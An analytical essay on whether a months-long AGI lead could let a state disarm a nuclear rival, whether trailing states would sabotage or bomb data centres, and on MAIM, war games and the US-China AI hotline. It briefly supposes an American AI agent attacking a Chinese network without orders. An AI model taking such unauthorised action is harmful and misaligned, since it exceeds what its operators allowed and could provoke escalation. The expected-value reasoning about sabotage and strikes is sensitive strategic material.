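None of the defeated armies in these examples had nuclear weapons. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a country with AGI might be able to win a war against everyone else at once, but identifies possible nuclear retaliation as the obvious problem. To dominate China or Russia, the leading country would have to disarm it first.

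Aschenbrenner thinks disarming a nuclear power is likely to become possible. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles by road. Millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak up on nuclear forces and sabotage them, and missile defences could intercept any missiles that were left. He also mentions entirely new technologies, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons from a distance. But this passage is about "a couple years of lead", and most of these methods require the leader to build equipment in enormous quantities.

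Amodei is much less certain, saying only that he is "not totally sure" the deterrent would hold against a country of geniuses. Besides attacks on submarines, he mentions influence operations against the people who run nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. He also imagines a takeover through propaganda and surveillance so gradual that there is never a clear moment to retaliate. He admits that these things may not be feasible but says the stakes are too high to count on that. This is a good reason for nuclear powers to protect their weapons better, as he recommends, but it isn't evidence that a disarming strike would work.

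In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (the same Press who debated the Gulf War) argued that nuclear weapons were becoming more vulnerable because better accuracy and better sensors were undermining the two main ways of protecting them, hardening and hiding. Their argument didn't depend on advanced AI. They calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance in 2017.

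That is an enormous change, and it comes from weapons that already exist. Two such warheads aimed at the same silo would destroy it 96 percent of the time if their failures were independent. At that rate, 12 out of 300 silos would still survive on average. Lieber and Press show convincingly that nuclear forces are less safe than many people assume, but this falls far short of showing that an attack could destroy all of them.

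Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead in AI could make a successful first strike possible. He notes that such a strike could begin and end a great-power war within hours, because the victim would have nothing left to retaliate with. His claim is about a large lead, and the American lead over China is currently well under a year by most measures.

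### Why it might survive

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued the other side in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. They described three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate: destroy all its weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

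Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and almost every other signal except low-frequency sound. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one could ruin the attack. That figure applies to the largest American submarines. China's current submarines are noisier and carry 12 missiles each, which would still be enough to deter most presidents.

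Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable. America probably has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so America has good material for training an AI to recognise them. Better analysis could greatly shrink the area that America would have to bomb. But China could hide the trucks under nets, build dummies, or drive the trucks faster.

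This seems the most plausible way for a lead of months to threaten a nuclear power. It needs only existing satellites, existing warheads and a better model to analyze the images, so the leader wouldn't have to build new hardware first. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are persuasive that cheap countermeasures exist, but less persuasive on whether China would have them in place in time. Winter-Levy concedes that the Soviet Union was slow to respond when America became quite good at tracking its submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s.

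AI might also help a country hide its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI could make military deception more effective and so act as a "fog of war machine". A model that recognises launchers in photographs very well should also be good at designing dummies that fool other models. If Geist is right, the follower could use AI to hide weapons about as well as the leader could use it to find them.

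Attacking communications would be faster than hunting for weapons, but the result would be hard to predict. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker couldn't rehearse against the real network without appearing to start a nuclear war. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be most useful for buying time while other forces found and destroyed the weapons.

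Missile defence looks least promising within a short lead. An intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive and can release decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says America may spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed torpedo that would bypass missile defences.

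Lalwani makes one large exception for a very fast AI takeoff, which she says "could really change the calculus". Their argument assumes that defenders have time to respond to each new threat, while the claim that a months-long lead would be decisive assumes that they don't. So the two sides disagree more about the speed of AI progress than about submarines.

### How perfect would a strike have to be?

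Suppose a rival has 600 nuclear weapons, roughly the number China had in 2025, and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability p. The chance that none survives is p⁶⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 60 | Practically zero |
| 99 percent | 6 | 0.2 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.6 | 55 percent |
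| 99.99 percent | 0.06 | 94 percent |

With a 99.9 percent success rate against each weapon, far better than Israel's defences managed against Iran, the attacker would still have a 45 percent chance of leaving at least one intact. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it could miss only about one weapon in 60,000 on average.

The best reply is that the attacker gets more than one chance at each weapon, so two good systems together could reach a reliability that no single system is likely to achieve. If a first strike destroys 99 percent of the weapons and missile defence stops 99 percent of the rest, only one in 10,000 gets through, and the chance of escaping retaliation rises to 94 percent.

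But these calculations assume that failures are independent, and they probably wouldn't be, because many of the 600 weapons would share a submarine, a base or a communications link. This correlation makes a perfect strike more likely. If the weapons fell into 60 groups that survived or were destroyed together, a 99.9 percent success rate against each group would give a 94 percent chance of destroying all 600.

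It also makes failure much worse. A cyberattack might have a 99 percent chance of disabling all 600 weapons and a 1 percent chance of disabling none. The average number of survivors would still be six, as in the second row of the table, but if the attack failed, the rival could fire all 600. Likewise, if a decoy works against both the satellites and the interceptors, the second layer adds very little.

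A government also can't know these probabilities beforehand. Nobody has tried a disarming strike against a large nuclear power, and a simulation can't include a backup system that the attacker hasn't discovered. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with certainty where every Chinese weapon was. Most presidents would doubt it, with good reason after the incidents of 2026. But a leader who feared that the rival was about to strike first might accept worse odds.

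### Finding submarines and reaching them

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI give an example that shows how a short lead in research differs from a short lead in weapons. In their example, detection science overtakes the Columbia-class submarines, which are meant to serve for decades. The US Navy can't redesign them each time somebody invents a better sensor.

The attacker's sensors would also be slow to deploy, so the submarines are less vulnerable than this suggests. Winter-Levy notes that a network covering even part of the ocean would need an enormous number of underwater vehicles, most of which can't stay at sea for long or communicate very far without giving themselves away. Some of the sensors would have to be placed in waters that the rival patrols.

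Suppose the leader discovers a new way to detect submarines and then needs five years to build and position the network. A rival six months behind makes the same discovery four and a half years before the network works. Once it realises that its submarines will be visible, it can use that time to change their routes, make decoys or rely more on other weapons, without building a network of its own. If the leader were three years ahead, the rival would still have two years' notice, though that might be too little to do much about the submarines themselves.

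The exception would be a discovery that worked with equipment already in the sea or in orbit. If old sonar recordings contained a signal that nobody had known how to extract, a software update might reveal submarines almost overnight. Pruet and colleagues mention long-standing efforts to use AI to separate signals from noise in magnetic detection, so the idea has some basis. The attacker would still have to confirm that it had found every submarine and keep track of them all until it struck.

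### Power without disarmament

A lead could be very valuable even if the rival kept its nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy argues that between nuclear powers, the side that cares more about a dispute and will take greater risks often does better than the side with more power. America's economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet America has to be careful on matters that Russia considers vital. He and Weisiger think nuclear weapons will continue to protect a country's most important interests, such as its territory and the survival of its government.

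They offer less protection for anything else. Amodei worries that a country with overwhelming drone swarms might call its rival's bluff, because it isn't clear anyone would start a nuclear war to stop drones, even if the drones were winning. Although it would still require the drones, that danger is more realistic than a perfect first strike, particularly in a fight over something that matters greatly to both nuclear powers but isn't the home territory of either.

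## Would a rival stand by while it fell behind?

The formula G = s × L assumes the follower would keep working at its own pace while the leader pulled away. A government that believed a few months could decide everything is unlikely to stand by, because it would have little time to act and, as far as it knew, no second chance.

### What a trailing state can do

Racing harder is the least dangerous response. The follower can spend more on chips and power stations, copy methods that already work, or steal the leader's model, much as the Soviet Union raced and spied when it trailed in nuclear weapons after 1945. China might even prefer to come second. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies do the pioneering, spy on them, and then put the technology to better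 use than they do. A government with that plan would not want to wreck the laboratories it was stealing from.

A follower that wants to slow the leader down could corrupt its training data, damage a data centre's cooling, or bribe an engineer. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that this is fairly easy at present, because most laboratories have lax security and the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground. They add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. China could do so by blockading Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But a blockade wouldn't affect the chips already running in American data centres, so it would do little to counter a six-month lead.

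The follower could also protect its nuclear weapons by dispersing them, building more, or keeping them ready to launch at short notice. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection, adds stranger possibilities, such as missiles that need no contact with their base after launch, or small nuclear devices smuggled into the enemy's country in advance. These show, as he intends, how hard it would be to escape retaliation, but they would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

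A rival could also attack openly. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with America, so data centres are already military targets. China would not necessarily be the attacker. Some American analysts want Washington to consider bombing Chinese data centres if China gets close to AGI first, and Mueller notes that a country that already had AGI might attack to stop others from catching up.

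Finally, the follower could bargain. It might accept limits on its own projects in return for a share of the technology and a promise that the leader will not use its advantage to attack. But the leader would have to keep that promise after it had become strong enough to break it.

### Why a promise isn't enough

War is so destructive that two governments should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers was that a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to exploit that power later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Robert Powell developed the idea in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), showing that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If the shift is small compared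 with what fighting would destroy, the two sides can still make a deal.

Suppose America and China are disputing something worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each of them. China has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 40 to it (half of 100, minus 10). If American AI will soon cut China's chance to 20 percent, fighting later will be worth only 10, and America will be able to impose a settlement worth little more than that to China. To keep the peace, America would have to give China something now that is worth about 30 and that America can't take back later. If AI would cut China's chance only to 45 percent, a concession worth 5 would be enough.

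This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which America uses a lead of about two years to offer China a deal. If America promised to share the benefits of superintelligence, China would have to rely on America's goodwill, because America would no longer need China's consent. America could make the offer more credible by handing over chips or a copy of the model immediately, but that would shorten the lead that gave it bargaining power.

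Fearon himself is not very worried about preventive war over AGI. He thinks nuclear powers will remain able to destroy each other's cities, so coming second would not expose China or America to conquest, and he sees no case for pre-emptive attacks or an intensive arms race. In terms of the example, he expects China's chance of defending what matters most to fall only slightly. Mueller would reply that governments act on what they believe, so China's leaders might attack if they mistakenly thought that coming second would expose them to conquest.

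### How much would it be worth paying?

Suppose a trailing government thinks that falling behind brings a 30 percent chance of a loss it values at 100. Doing nothing then costs it 30 on average. An action that halves the chance reduces the average loss to 15, so the action pays if it costs less than 15. More generally, if p is the chance of the loss, V its size, and r the share of the danger that the action removes, acting pays if

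cost < p × r × V

In judging an action, the government has to count the risk of starting a war as well as the direct harm to itself. Suppose the loss it fears counts as 100 and a nuclear war would be twice as bad, at 200. If covert sabotage does direct harm of 1 and has a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, its total expected harm is 3. Openly bombing data centres might do direct harm of 5 and carry a 15 percent chance of nuclear war, for a total of 35. The table assumes that each action would halve the danger.

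| Chance of the loss if the government does nothing | Most that acting can cost | Covert sabotage (3) | Open attack (35) | Nuclear war (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.5 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| 30 percent | 15 | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| 60 percent | 30 | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| 80 percent | 40 | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay |

Sabotage is worthwhile even if the government is fairly doubtful about the danger, but an open attack is worthwhile only if the government is at least 70 percent sure of it. Nuclear war is never worthwhile here, because even a certain loss counts as a harm of only 100. A government that was 80 percent sure would still try sabotage first, since in this example it removes just as much danger and does much less harm. An open attack becomes attractive once sabotage has failed or looks hopeless.

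The numbers are invented, and a government that considered subjugation no better than annihilation would accept much greater risks. But the options would probably rank in the same order for most plausible numbers, which suggests that people who worry only about a sudden war may be focusing on the wrong risk.

A short lead also makes sabotage more tempting, because setting America back six months would erase a six-month lead, whereas a two-year lead would take a long campaign to wear down. The saboteur would have to hit several companies, though, or an undamaged one would preserve most of the lead.

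### Gradual and abrupt advantages

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI argue that the danger of an attack depends on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or suddenly. They imagine two nations, one permanently behind, in which the leader can race ahead or agree to rough parity, and the follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as the leader puts in more resources, the follower would be worse off if it attacked and could tolerate the result of waiting. If AI suddenly brings a decisive advantage, the follower has a much stronger reason to attack before that happens.

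The worked example gives the same result. With a gradual advantage, the follower might see a 10 percent chance of a loss of 30. Halving that chance reduces its expected loss by only 1.5, so sabotage would be a mistake even if it set the follower back by only 3. With an abrupt advantage, the follower might see a 60 percent chance of a loss of 100, and halving that chance reduces its expected loss by 30.

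Pruet and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas. Their example is hacking, and the 2026 tests suggest that spiky AI is the closest of their cases to today's AI. A country that fears its rival's hackers can strengthen its own defences, which is cheaper and safer than bombing the rival.

The contrast assumes that the follower knows which case it is in. Before an abrupt jump, it has only forecasts, and afterwards it may be too late to act. An abrupt jump therefore gives the follower a stronger motive to attack and less time to do so. In the earlier example of a tenfold burst of AI progress, suppose a follower six months behind took four months to notice, decide and act. The gap would have grown from six months to three and a half years, but the follower's own burst would start two months later, so it might reasonably wait. At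 a fiftyfold speed-up, the gap after four months would be almost 17 years, and waiting would look much more dangerous.

### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also give reason to avoid one. People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care about their own survival. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and would have good reason to attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that anyone who accepts these assumptions should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, but they don't claim that the assumptions are true.

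They think a rival would stay passive only in three cases. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have less reason to race. America might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely given the electricity, chips and people involved. Or the rival might think it has a good enough chance of winning, in which case the race is close and nobody can spare time for safety. Successful spying would let the rival keep up, but if America made spying impossible, the rival would have one less alternative to force.

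The third condition probably describes the present. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Tighter chip controls might change that. If they lengthened the lead as much as Anthropic hopes, China would have one less reason to be patient. Advocates of a longer lead tend to leave out this drawback, although China might tolerate being even two years behind if it had plenty of nuclear weapons.

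Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could escape the trap by agreeing not to build superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, holding back requires very little trust. If q is the chance that the other side will hold back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above about 11 percent. But this depends on the low value given to winning alone, which reflects fears of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. If winning alone were worth 9, q would have to be above 50 percent, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree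 mainly about the value of winning alone, which game theory can't determine.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that rivals will interfere, and they try to make the interference orderly. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Under MAIM, any country that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert damage, and could escalate to cyberattacks and eventually missile strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every country from making such a bid.

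Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI development has no equally clear line. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold objects that rivals may not see the critical moment, because they can't observe one another's projects well and AI abilities can jump suddenly. They might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to such projects, notes that enforcement by attack assumes there is a stage at which outsiders can detect progress and still stop it.

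Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They also propose that a rival has gone too far when a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation without human help. They don't think this line has to be precise. America has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested the threshold. Inspections of data centres could make the line for AI clearer over time.

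These points answer the objection about precision reasonably well, but the objection about visibility less well. Inspectors don't yet have a way to tell such a data centre from an ordinary one, so each government would have to rely on its spies.

Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that the explosion might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it lasting months to years. That answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lead of months would be decisive, because an explosion slow enough for rivals to sabotage is also slow enough for a follower six months behind to start its own. If the explosion takes only three weeks, the lead could well be decisive, but MAIM could not prevent it.

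Abecassis and others also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or has the project destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would still slow a determined racer, because it would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres. If a country with a six-month lead spent six months moving its computers into hardened buildings, it would lose that lead before any sabotage took place.

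A government that wants to avoid this kind of brinkmanship can build defences instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises America to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which country is ahead. The advice may suit the trailing country even better, because defences reduce the danger of falling behind without giving the leader a reason to retaliate.

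### Reasons to do nothing

A rival might still fail to act, because it would have to risk a war on a guess about how close a big American project was to success. Its spies would know that the project existed, since nobody can hide a gigawatt of electricity demand, but not whether success was a month or five years away. Pruet and colleagues warn that important discoveries inside a small data centre may be practically invisible from outside.

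A rival might also not believe the danger is real. Most governments have heard many exaggerated claims about AI, some of them from people raising money for it. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control a private company's AGI, and the Pentagon's long court battle with Anthropic would support that doubt. A RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examines whether there is a risk of preventive attack, and Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, summarizes its answer as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". American officials who say publicly that the winner will take everything therefore make an attack on America slightly more likely.

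Fear of escalation may be the best reason for restraint. China would be attacking a country with several thousand nuclear warheads, and it could not be sure how an American president would respond to the destruction of a data centre in Virginia. A takeoff could also be over before a government decided what to do. Of the four reasons, only this last one depends on the very fast intelligence explosion that a decisive months-long lead would require.

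American leaders had a similar debate about China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be so dangerous that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about stopping it, possibly by force. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that Chinese nuclear weapons would not change the balance of power enough to justify the harm and risks of an attack, which at best would delay the programme by a few years. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one in October. American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium from a plant that analysts didn't think was ready, so a strike might have missed that plant.

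Restraint made sense because China would remain much weaker than America for decades after its first test. In the terms of the worked example, the feared loss was small. The episode is good evidence that governments hesitate when the threat is gradual, the intelligence is poor and an attack would delay the threat only briefly, but it is weaker evidence of how a government would act if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within the year.

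In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Israel had apparently tried covert methods first. In 1979 saboteurs damaged parts of the reactor in a French warehouse, and in 1980 somebody murdered one of the programme's leading scientists in Paris. Many people blame Israeli agents for both. The open attack came after sabotage had not done enough, which fits the worked example well.

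The reactor never operated, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme, which survived until the Gulf War. Destroying a data centre might have the same effect. The delay would also be shorter if other data centres could take over the work.

In both of these cases the country considering an attack was the stronger one, and its target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country behind in AI would be the weaker one, and its target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The nearest precedent may be Japan in 1941. Its planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 percent of American strength to about 30 percent by 1944, and Japan was already under an American oil embargo. They attacked a country they knew to be much stronger because they expected their position to get worse. America had no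 nuclear weapons then, so it is hard to say how far the example applies to China, but it does show that the weaker side does not always wait.

### What does Beijing believe?

Chinese officials talk much less about superintelligence than about using AI. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI development should be oriented towards applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, aims for over 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. These priorities suggest that the government doesn't expect one laboratory to settle the balance of power. But the city of Beijing issued measures to promote AGI in 2023, and the founder of DeepSeek has described AGI as his company's goal.

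Public plans are poor evidence of what a government fears, since one that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would be unlikely to announce it. China's leaders may also have changed their minds since Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack. Still, if they mainly want to spread AI through the economy, they have more reason to catch up with and copy the country ahead than to bomb it.

The results of war games are more worrying. Katzke and Futerman cite *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which draws on dozens of sessions of the game Intelligence Rising. Players who were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect runners-up to feel justified in attacking, because no treaty guarantees their independence once someone else has radically transformative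 AI. In AI 2027, whose preparation included about 25 tabletop exercises, China responds to falling behind by stealing the leading American model, and the American president retaliates with cyberattacks.

Both games were designed by people who already took powerful AI seriously, and their players did not risk losing real cities. The games are useful for finding moves that nobody had considered, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real government would attack.

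### The hotline

In September 2026 America and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump had renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version of the agreement, which calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Asked about the new term, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The American name is therefore very weak evidence that China expects superintelligence.

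The two governments planned their next exchange for November. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release.

Analysts who spoke to VOA expected modest results. Paul Triolo thought the two governments would probably use the channel if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. But each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. McGuire thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

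A channel like this could prevent an accidental war. After the incidents of 2026, it is easy to imagine an American AI agent attacking a Chinese network without orders, and Beijing mistaking this for the start of a deliberate attack. A quick, believable explanation might stop China from responding. The channel does much less about a shift in power, since neither government has promised to limit what it builds or to accept inspections. Sharing test methods might be a small step toward such commitments. Deliberate sabotage would also undermine the channel, because a government told that an attack was an accident would have to decide whether to believe it.

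### Showing a lead or hiding it

A lead can deter or coerce a rival only if the rival knows about it. If America wanted to use its superior AI to make China give up a claim or accept a treaty, it would have to show what the AI could do. China could then start copying it, repairing its own weaknesses, hiding its missiles or planning sabotage. If America kept its lead secret, it might surprise China, but it would have no extra bargaining power in the meantime. If China discovered the secret, it would probably assume the worst.

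The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long studied this choice in "Conceal or Reveal?" (2020), which Pruet and colleagues cite. They found that it depends on how well the rival could respond and on whether the state has other secret capabilities to fall back on. Hacking capabilities are easy to counter once revealed. A government that proves it can shut down a particular Chinese radar shows China which radar to fix. This is a problem for the claim about a months-long lead, which relies mainly on hacking.

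Faster research is easier to reveal, because a rival can't patch it. America could publish a few astonishing scientific results and let China draw its own conclusions. Sarah Kreps, in her collection with colleagues, thinks this kind of openness could make the race safer, because in her view the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, worries that speed itself leads companies and governments to cut corners.

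Kreps is probably right if AI brings a gradual advantage, because a better-informed China would learn that it had time. But if the advantage would be abrupt and decisive, openness would confirm China's fears while it could still act on them.
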